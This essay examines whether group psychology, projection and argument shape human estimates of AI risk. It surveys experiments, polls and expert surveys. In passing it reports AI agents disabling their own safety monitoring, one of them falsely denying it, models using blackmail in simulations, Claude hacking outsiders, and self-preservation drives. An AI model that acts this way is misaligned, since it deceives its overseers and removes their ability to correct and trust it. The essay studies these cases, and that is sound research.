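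Some premises rest on analogies, which leave more room for projection. Besides the argument about scores, Hinton told the Toronto audience that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. That comparison draws on living things, which evolved to look after themselves, so Pinker's objection applies to it but not to the argument about scores. A listener who doubts the analogy can still accept the argument about scores, but someone who found the analogy frightening may not have distinguished between the two.

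### Two readings of the same behaviour

AI agents have sometimes acted against human oversight, and people disagree about why. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). It had not determined whether the agents followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

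Suppose a false denial is three times as likely from an agent that tends to evade monitoring as from one that is merely overzealous. A man who put the chance of evasion at 10% should raise it to 25%, and a woman who put it at 50% should raise it to 75%. Both have updated correctly, but they disagree because they started from different beliefs. If the woman started at 50% only because AI feels alien to her, her conclusion is distorted even though she made no mistake in reading the report.

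People may also interpret the evidence unfairly. In 1979, the psychologist Thomas Pettigrew described a tendency to blame an outgroup member's bad behaviour on character and an ingroup member's on circumstances. Someone who sees AI as an outgroup might call an AI agent's false statement a lie, while someone who thinks of AI as a friend might call the same statement a mistake.

Researchers could test this by dividing participants into two teams with a coin toss and giving each team an AI agent. Everyone would read the same account of an agent that weakened its monitoring, but half would be told the agent belonged to their own team and half that it belonged to the other. They would then estimate how likely it was that the agent did this to escape oversight. A coin toss carries no information about an agent's motives, so a higher estimate for the other team's agent would be a distortion.

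Agents that put their tasks ahead of the people overseeing them are misaligned whether or not they mean to escape, so the benign reading is less reassuring than it sounds. Russell's coffee robot is also over-persistent, since it disables a person only to finish its task. Why agents do this still affects what developers should do next. Clearer instructions might fix overzealousness, while an agent that tends to evade monitoring might simply behave better when it knows someone is checking.

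### What language models have learned about "us" and "them"

Group psychology might also affect AI systems, because language models learn from text by people who divide the world into groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences with beginnings such as "We are", and the later published version covered 77. Almost all the foundation models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, wrote more positively about "us" and more negatively about "them", as did some of the models with that training. The bias was about as strong as in humans.

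The "we" in such a sentence could refer to a family, a football club or a nation. The study therefore shows that models have learned a human way of talking about groups, not that they regard AI as their own group. Hu and colleagues also found that selecting training text more carefully and training the models further could reduce the bias.

An experiment on AI agents bears more directly on the fear that machines will side against people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the source of reports in 2026 that AI agents are biased against humans. The researchers divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent share out points between two others, much as people do in minimal group experiments. Each agent chose from 13 options, in which more points for one recipient meant fewer for the other. Depending on the version of the task, the outgroup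 lost two points, one point or half a point for each point the ingroup gained.

When all the recipients were AI agents, the agents favoured their own group in all three versions. When Wang and colleagues told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism disappeared, and the agents chose options near the middle, much as they did when both recipients came from the same group. This is almost the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But the bias could persist when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans. Wang and colleagues infer that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, but follow it only while they believe a human is present.

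A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. If the 64 agents ran on the same language model, they were much less independent of one another than 64 people would be. The agents were handing out points, so the experiment did not test whether they would harm anyone.

If group biases in machines carry over to more serious decisions, a person who expects AI to behave like a rival group would be partly right. This danger would be separate from the one Omohundro and Bostrom described.

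The two dangers would produce different behaviour. An agent with a group bias would favour other AI systems over people even when this didn't help with its task. An agent that followed only its incentives would have the same reason to switch off another AI system as to switch off a human if either kept it from getting the coffee.

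## Do arguments move people's risk estimates more than group cues do?

Someone who has heard the incentive argument may still base their opinion of AI on something like a picture of a menacing robot or an article that keeps calling AI systems "them". Several experiments have tested how people respond to messages about AI, some by changing a cue that carries little evidence and others by changing what the message claimed. Most measured attitudes instead of probabilities, but some of their results can be compared as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

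### Pronouns, pictures and verbs

*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025), published in Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin, links a very small group cue, the use of "we" rather than "I", to a greater perception of threat from AI. The paper proposes "scope expansion" as the reason, which presumably means that "we" makes people think about harm to more people.

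That would not necessarily be a bias. A dentist may be sure that many people will lose their jobs to AI but that she won't, so she should see more of a threat to "us" than to "me". The pronoun would distort her judgment only if it changed her answer to a question that means the same thing whichever pronoun is used, such as how likely AI is to cause a blackout in her city.

Frightening pictures seem to have little effect. In a nationally representative American survey, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots and menacing film AIs with no picture. The pictures did not influence opinions about developing, funding or banning AI, but the text did. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. It was reasonable to ignore the film robots, since they are not evidence about real AI.

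Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of humanlike wording, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed the answers of 815 Americans with no background in computing, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites like Netflix. Each explanation had two versions with the same facts, one of which used humanlike wording. For example, the humanlike version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them".

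The wording made almost no difference. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. When people were asked whether they agreed that humans may lose control of AI, their answers were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible.

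Humanlike verbs can give readers some evidence about a system. A journalist may write that a system "decides" because it acts without waiting for instructions, and a reader who trusts the journalist could reasonably become more worried. Readers in this experiment don't seem to have made that inference or a biased one. However, they read the texts only once, and Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years of reading about machines that "think" and "want".

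### A social network without people

In a 2026 preprint, *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, 170 Americans read a short article about either social media used only by AI agents or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about AI-only social media saw AI as more of an existential threat, and heavy AI users accounted for most of the difference.

It is easy to see a group of machines talking among themselves as "them", but the article also contained information relevant to risk. Agents that can exchange messages with little human oversight could share ways of getting around their restrictions, which is a reason to worry about control. Heavy users may have seen this more quickly, but the experiment had only 170 participants, so differences between subgroups are uncertain. The other article may also have reassured its readers.

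In a better test, both articles would describe agents exchanging the same messages, but one would call the system a social network and the other a shared database. Any difference in readers' risk estimates would then come from the social label.

### When the text is about danger

In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the fifth group of 97 people read about the dangers of AI. Their texts came from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models used blackmail. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing.

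The result for loss of control was inconclusive, but the researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers to different questions. Before reading, people considered fairly mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards they considered whether humans might be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme.

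Comparison with the neutral texts gets around this problem, because everyone answered the same questions. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read about danger and by about 0.35 among those who read neutral texts about language models. Reading about danger therefore raised agreement by about 0.21 points relative to the neutral texts, or 5% of the scale's four-point range. The table shows the same comparison for three of the outcomes.

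| Outcome | Humanlike instead of plain wording | Texts about danger instead of neutral texts about language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control of AI | +1% | +5% |
| Confidence in safety testing | −1% | −14% |
| Belief that AI is good for society | +1% | −13% |

The content of the texts mattered more than their wording, although the 5% difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. The technology people read about also mattered. Agreement that humans may lose control fell by about 0.72 points among those who read about recommendation systems, twice as much as among those who read neutral texts about language models. The language model group had a good reason to stay more worried. They had read that nobody fully understands language models, and one of the later statements was that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands.

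Arguments can't be credited with the whole effect of the texts that presented AI as dangerous. Those texts also included the regrets of Geoffrey Hinton, a famous scientist, and a story about a machine that threatened to expose an affair. Readers could have become more worried because of the arguments, Hinton's reputation or the thought of a scheming machine.

The texts that presented AI as dangerous may also have made it seem more human. People who read them described a conversation with a chatbot in more humanlike terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.7 falls in the range they treat as inconclusive elsewhere. If the effect is real, humanlike descriptions could be a result of worry about AI as well as a cause of it.

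### Headlines about extinction

Much shorter messages can also have an effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines about AI as an existential risk, each with a few opening lines. Other groups saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

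The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.28 points on a five-point scale (7% of the scale) in the first experiment and by 0.25 points (6%) in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale instead, the increase was 0.31 points (3%) and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

People seem to have responded partly to what the headlines claimed. If the headlines had only made them uneasy about AI in general, their ratings of its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, should have risen about as much. Those ratings rose by only 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, and the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after the correction. The comparison is imperfect because people already rated the immediate harms higher, which left less room for an increase.

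The capability question only approximates a risk estimate, because participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone can think that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments. Headlines also leave little room for an argument, so participants may have been responding mainly to the news that serious people were worried.

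*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about existential risk are a poor way to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid reminders of death. This is compatible with the headline experiments, since people can raise their estimate of a danger without acting on it.

### A nearer date for job losses

An argument should have more effect when it gives stronger reasons. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested something close to this in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast.

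When researchers combined the results for three forecast dates, people who read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group. But nearer dates did not generally increase concern, and the forecasts did not change support for policies such as a universal basic income. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable.

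Only the 2060 forecast produced a significant result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond to the substance of what they read. A cashier who will retire in 2045 has no reason to fear for her own job because of a forecast for 2060, but she does have reason to fear a forecast for 2026 if she believes it. She may not believe it, or reading about job losses may bring the worry to mind almost regardless of the details. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A significant result for 2060 alone also does not prove that this forecast had a larger effect than the other two.

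### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed the case for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report what 89 attendees thought before and after the event.

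Unlike the other experiments, this survey asked for a probability. Attendees estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each. A median in the range from 40% to 60% counts as 50%, and the next possible value is 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

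In terms of Bayes' rule, the average change was equivalent to evidence about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not:

(56.9 ÷ 43.1) ÷ (50.5 ÷ 49.5) ≈ 1.3

The attendees chose to come, and there was no control group. Their estimates might have risen partly because they felt expected to be more worried after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and those who did may have been the most interested. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

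Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard a little about it, 10 points among those with moderate familiarity, and three points among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. One would expect this pattern from people who were weighing arguments, because someone who has already taken an argument into account should not change her estimate when she hears it again.

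But people who already knew the arguments did not start out with higher estimates than newcomers, as they should have if hearing the arguments raises estimates permanently. Perhaps the effect fades after a few weeks, or people who read more about the subject also encounter good counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to spend an evening considering human extinction may also be unusually worried to begin with. A second survey a few months later would have shown whether the newcomers kept their higher estimates.

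### Are strong cues as powerful as arguments?

In these studies, people's answers mostly changed by between 3% and 14% of the scale when they read or heard about catastrophic risk. Humanlike wording moved answers by about 1%. However, this comparison is hardly fair, because changing a few verbs is a very weak cue compared with eight pages of alarming news or an hour of discussion.

A stronger cue can have as large an effect as the texts about danger. In the robot experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, the android raised realistic threat scores by about 10% of the scale, but only among participants who heard that robots outperformed people. A cue may change how people interpret the claim that comes with it, so the effects of cues and content cannot simply be added.

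### A race with a rival nation

Talk of an AI race gives people a human outgroup to worry about, which could make them less concerned about AI itself, or at least about their own country's AI.

People seem to trust an AI more when it is on their side. EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), a conference programme, summarises four studies by Tobias Wingen, Marlene Altenmüller and Angela Dorrough with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany. The researchers varied a language model's supposed political ideology, and people trusted the model more when that ideology matched their own. A shared ideology might be some evidence that a model will give advice the user likes, but it is little evidence that the model is safe.

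The same programme describes four studies by Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett, run in the United States, Britain and Australia, that come closest to testing rivalry between nations. In a survey of 913 people, support for deregulating AI was higher among those who felt more threatened by an outgroup's AI and among those who trusted AI more. The researchers then showed people messages about the threat of an outgroup developing AI. Across two experiments with 762 people, the messages increased perceived threat but not explicit support for deregulation. In the last experiment, with 595 people, the messages made people more willing to accept the removal of existing rules. The researchers attribute this to softer attitudes, such as tolerating the change and thinking well of the leader who made it.

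It would be easy to conclude that rivalry had made people less worried about AI, but the studies did not measure risk estimates. Someone can accept weaker rules while believing that they make AI more dangerous. Suppose a man thinks there is a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe if his country keeps its safety rules and a 6% chance if it drops them. He also thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will use AI to dominate his country if the rules stay, and 5% if they go. If he considers the two outcomes equally bad and adds up the chances, he gets:

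keeping the rules = 4% + 10% = 14%

dropping the rules = 6% + 5% = 11%

He will support deregulation even though he thinks it makes an AI catastrophe half as likely again.

News that a rival country is catching up is also a reason to raise one's estimate of the chance of an accident, because companies at home may rush and test their systems less. Someone who responds to the news by judging accidents less likely is therefore probably making a mistake, but it may be reasonable to become more willing to accept the risk.

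A pre-ChatGPT experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* suggests that appeals to rivalry have limited effect. Americans read one of three short articles or none. The article saying the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China barely changed anyone's views. But all participants, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the article could add little to their sense of rivalry.

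The other two articles warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The one that quoted Elon Musk significantly reduced support for investing in military AI, but the one that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people did not. If a shared identity as humans made people more cautious, the Hawking article should have reduced support at least as much. However, the articles quoted different speakers, which may also have affected the results.

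Polls suggest that rivalry with China has not overcome Americans' caution about AI. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, found that 43% thought the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI would be a greater safety risk than the United States developing AI rapidly, but 66% preferred policies that limit rapid development. In April 2026, most voters surveyed for Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The strength of the rivalry cue probably also depends on politics. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a June survey that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

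### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Whether it persuades people also depends on who makes it, how vivid it is and what the audience already believes. None of the experiments above can show whether the case for AI risk is sound, however much or little it persuaded people.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. It compared pairs of short stories about dangers such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both kinds increased concern, but the stories about a victim increased it more.

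Someone estimating a risk should learn more from statistics than from a single victim's story, because the story shows only that the harm can happen, not how often it does. But the experiment measured concern, and a story may properly increase concern by helping readers understand how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it. The increase would be a mistake only if the story also led readers to think the harm was more common than the statistics indicate.

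People can accept a sound argument for a bad reason. Someone might agree with Russell about the coffee robot because she pictures it gloating as it presses the button. Her risk estimate would rise after she read an argument about incentives, but it would rise because she imagined malice. A study that recorded only her estimates before and after reading would count her as persuaded by the argument.

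### The missing experiment

Freire and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that researchers still need to test what anthropomorphic framing contributes to fears about future AI. To test this, researchers would have to describe the same harm in different ways and ask participants how likely it is.

The harm could be a blackout of at least 24 hours in a large city before 2032, caused by an AI system that locks out its operators. Half of the participants would read a hostile account, in which the system comes to resent the people who control it and wants to hurt them. The other half would read an account based on incentives, in which the company rewards the system for every hour it keeps the power on and gives it no reward while it is switched off, so the system learns to stop people from switching it off. The accounts would be equally long and describe equally capable systems.

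Within each half, some people would read about "us" and "them", and others about "people" and "the system". A note would tell everyone that a computer had chosen the wording at random. The wording would then be no evidence of the writer's opinion, so any effect on the estimates would be a distortion. The note might weaken the cue, which would make a positive result more convincing and a negative one less so.

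Suppose the average estimates came out like this:

| Account of the blackout | "People" and "the system" | "Us" and "them" |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile motive | 12% | 18% |
| Incentives | 12% | 13% |

If the group cue added six points to the risk estimates of people who read the account of a hostile machine, but only one point for people who read the account based on incentives, then thinking about incentives would mostly protect people from the cue. Critics would also be right that group psychology inflates fears of a malicious machine. If the cue added six points for both accounts, the incentive argument would offer no such protection. A negative effect for either account would mean that the cue lowered people's estimates of the danger.

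A difference between the two rows would be harder to interpret because the accounts make different claims about how AI works, and a reader may have good reason to find one more likely than the other.

All participants should also estimate the chance that a solar storm will cause an equally long blackout. A storm involves no outgroup, so if the words "us" and "them" raised that estimate too, the wording would simply have made people more anxious in general.

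Adding two groups could test whether readers follow the logic of the incentive account. One would read only a description of the system and its job. The other would read a flawed version of the incentive account, in which the system earns full marks for every hour it is switched off and so gains nothing by locking anyone out. If the flawed version raised estimates above those of the description-only group by as much as the intact version did, readers would be responding to the story instead of the incentive.

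The experiment would need about 2,000 people across the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference between the cue's effects in the table, assuming individual estimates typically varied by about 20 points around the average. If the difference were only two points, it would need more than 12,500 people, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

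## Are experts less prone to these biases than the public?

Nearly all the experiments on threat, similarity and projection tested members of the public. Experts know more about how AI systems work, so they may rely less on gut feelings. But many experts have built their careers on AI, which could bias their judgment in ways that don't affect the public.

Experts are less negative about AI than the public. Pew Research Center asked both groups the same question in a survey published in April 2025. Among the experts, who had taken part in AI conferences, 15% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 51% of American adults. Public opinion has not improved since then. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected Americans and found more negative than positive views in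 every one. In the latest Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

An expert may be calm about AI risk because she understands the technology or because she doesn't want to think badly of her life's work, so low concern is not a sign of low bias.

### Two surveys that are hard to compare

Poll questions about excitement and concern over AI cover topics ranging from job applications to war. Those about catastrophe are closer to risk estimates, but pollsters ask experts and the public different questions about it.

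In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the largest survey of experts, the research group AI Impacts questioned thousands of researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI.

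These figures do not show that the public is more worried than experts. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% falls in the less worried 60% of the expert survey, but she could still tell a pollster that she is very concerned. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is probably right if "a risk" includes a very small one, but the poll doesn't show whether a typical American has 1% or 50% in mind. The expert survey is also three years older than the poll, and AI improved a great deal between the two.

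When asked to choose, 52% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the public has an outgroup here, it may be the people who make and use AI more than the machines. However, someone who is more concerned about human misuse can still overestimate the danger from AI agents.

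Some experts have the same priorities. When Field asked respondents for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations", not evil AI. Another criticised a text Field had given respondents, saying that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" were overtaking the country. Experts can evidently also think in terms of "us" and "them", including when "they" are other people.

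### Tools and agents

Field's survey is the most direct attempt to find out why experts disagree. Field emailed it to 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Because only about 10% replied, the results may overrepresent people who already had strong opinions about AI safety.

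Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

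The table shows the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
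| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagreed least about self-preservation. If safety researchers were worried mainly because they project a survival instinct onto machines, they should have differed most from their colleagues on this topic. Instead, they differed most on whether the risks are overstated and whether people could switch the machines off. This is only weak evidence because there were very few safety researchers. Their averages for all nine statements are exactly consistent with a group of seven.

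The clusters are groups of beliefs that tend to go together. They don't show that experts divide into two separate camps, because the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes. Field also drew the clusters from the statements with the strongest correlations, so the pattern may look neater than it would have with all nine statements.

The correlation between these beliefs is also unsurprising. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has good reason to think that people can turn it off, and therefore that the danger is overstated. A correlation between logically unrelated beliefs would be better evidence of loyalty to a camp. One of the nine statements, that some AIs may have a welfare people should care about, came close to providing such a test. Answers to it had little correlation with the other beliefs, although the safety researchers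 agreed with it more than the rest did.

### Does learning the arguments make experts worry?

Many experts barely knew instrumental convergence, the theory behind the incentive argument. It holds that agents with different goals would seek many of the same useful means. In Field's detailed results, 21% of experts knew the concept well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which seems inconsistent with these results.

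Experts who were more familiar with the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for controlling AI systems that become more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

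Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is just as plausible that worrying about AI leads people to read more about its dangers. The safety researchers alone could also account for much of the correlation, since they knew the concepts and were the most concerned. In a sample this size, 21% is only about 23 people.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk, then rated the statements again. The warnings had no clear effect. That counts slightly against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, but only 87 people got far enough to be included, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed anything except a large effect. The Harvard event did not make self-described experts more worried either.

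One result makes it hard to rule out projection among experts. Although 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AIs. Even if the other 37% all agreed, 14% of the sample must have agreed without knowing the concept. Some of them may have worked out the argument independently, but others may have assumed that an intelligent machine would want to live, as people do. The statement refers to "drives" that "spontaneously emerge", so experts could agree with it for either reason.

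### Weeks of discussion

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would reduce experts' disagreement about AI risk, as it should if they disagreed only because they hadn't understood one another. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), had 22 people who disagreed about the risk spend weeks reading, discussing and making forecasts. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

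At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much toward the other. In terms of Bayes' rule, the gap was very large:

(20 ÷ 80) ÷ (0.12 ÷ 99.88) ≈ 208

To reach the concerned group's estimate, a sceptic would need to see evidence that is about 208 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't. Few arguments are that strong, so it's not surprising that open-minded people would still disagree after several weeks.

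The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

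Most of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These points are much like the premises of the incentive argument, and none of them requires AI to hate anyone. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. So most of the sceptics did not dismiss the danger altogether.

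We can't tell from the results whether camp loyalty played a part. Someone who doesn't want to let her side down will keep her estimate the same, but so will someone who has listened carefully and found the arguments weak. The researchers also chose participants because they disagreed, which may have made the participants feel they represented a side.

### Careers, money and camps

Experts may find it threatening to hear that their work is dangerous. A chemist who has spent 20 years on a pesticide has more to lose than her neighbour if it turns out to be poisonous. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) cites older research finding that experts tend to be especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own field.

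Their own surveys, from spring 2021, found something similar for AI. They compared 3,524 American adults with 425 master's students who had recently finished a graduate course in AI, nearly all of whom had worked in a technical field. The students supported the use of AI more than the public did, but were no more supportive of regulating it. Wounded professional pride could explain this, but so could their knowledge of AI or an interest in technology that led them to take the course. The researchers did not ask the students whether they took criticism of AI as criticism of themselves.

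O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured cultural values, such as individualism and general scepticism about technology, and concluded that these were important drivers of attitudes toward AI. In their statistical model, they assumed that values shape opinions of AI and not the reverse. They considered this reasonable because AI was too minor a topic in 2021 to change anyone's basic values, but that is harder to argue now.

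Financial interest could also bias experts. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, with average ratings of 3.57 and 3.27. The survey included only about 14 people from industry, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Field asked where people worked but not whether they owned shares in an AI company, so the survey is a poor measure of financial interest. Safety researchers have a financial interest too, because they might lose funding if everyone decided that AI was harmless.

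An incident in 2026 shows how hard it is to identify a motive. The AI company Anthropic wrote to Congress about cases in which its model Claude had hacked outsiders, and attributed them to a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter may reflect the tendency to blame circumstances when one's own side behaves badly. But the company may have been protecting its business, or its engineers may have studied the logs and sincerely thought the configuration was at fault. Amodei pointed out that one could suggest ulterior motives even for Anthropic's costliest safety decisions.

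Self-selection can create a large gap between experts even if their jobs don't change anyone's views. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 machine learning students think AI is very dangerous. Half of those 100 go into safety research, along with nine of the other 900. Of the 59 people in safety research, 50 (85%) then think AI is very dangerous, compared with about 5% of the 941 who chose other work. A survey would find two groups with opposite views, as Field's did. To measure self-selection, researchers would have to ask students for their risk estimates before they chose a career and again several years later, which none of these studies did.

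Camp loyalty is also largely unmeasured. Field observes that online debate about existential risk has begun to turn tribal, with each side calling the other "doomers" or "accelerationists". A researcher could test whether camp loyalty affects judgment by giving experts an unfamiliar argument and telling half of them that a well-known worrier wrote it and the other half that a well-known sceptic did. If experts rated the argument higher when they thought someone in their own camp wrote it, they would be judging the author as well as the reasoning. That would sometimes be reasonable, because an author's record is some evidence, but the gap should shrink once readers have checked each step themselves.

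### What nobody has given the experts

No published study appears to have both measured threat, outgroup homogeneity or projection in AI experts and asked them for risk estimates. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that Americans felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, but they surveyed the general public. Field asked experts about their beliefs but not for probabilities. The forecasters in the long discussions did give probabilities, without filling in threat scales.

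The nearest evidence comes from people who have technical backgrounds or use AI often. In the study by Longoni and colleagues, people trained in computing still generalised from one algorithm's failure to another. In the study by He and colleagues, frequent use of AI did not noticeably reduce projection. But few participants in either study are likely to have been AI researchers, and frequent users' experience is very different from that of people who build AI systems.

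Experts might share the public's biases, have weaker versions of them or have different ones. A machine learning engineer who sees the code every day may never think of a model as part of an outgroup. She may also become attached to it and take criticism of it personally. Either tendency could explain the finding that experts are less concerned than the public.

### A judgment that others can check

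When psychologists can't measure a person's biases, others can still examine the person's stated reasons. For example, Anthropic argued in an August 2026 report on its models that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

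Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a series of numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Other claims concern how likely people are to prevent the harm if a model is misaligned. METR's main reason for agreeing with the report's conclusion is closest to the first claim, so a reader who trusts Anthropic's alignment work less than Anthropic does can still accept that conclusion.

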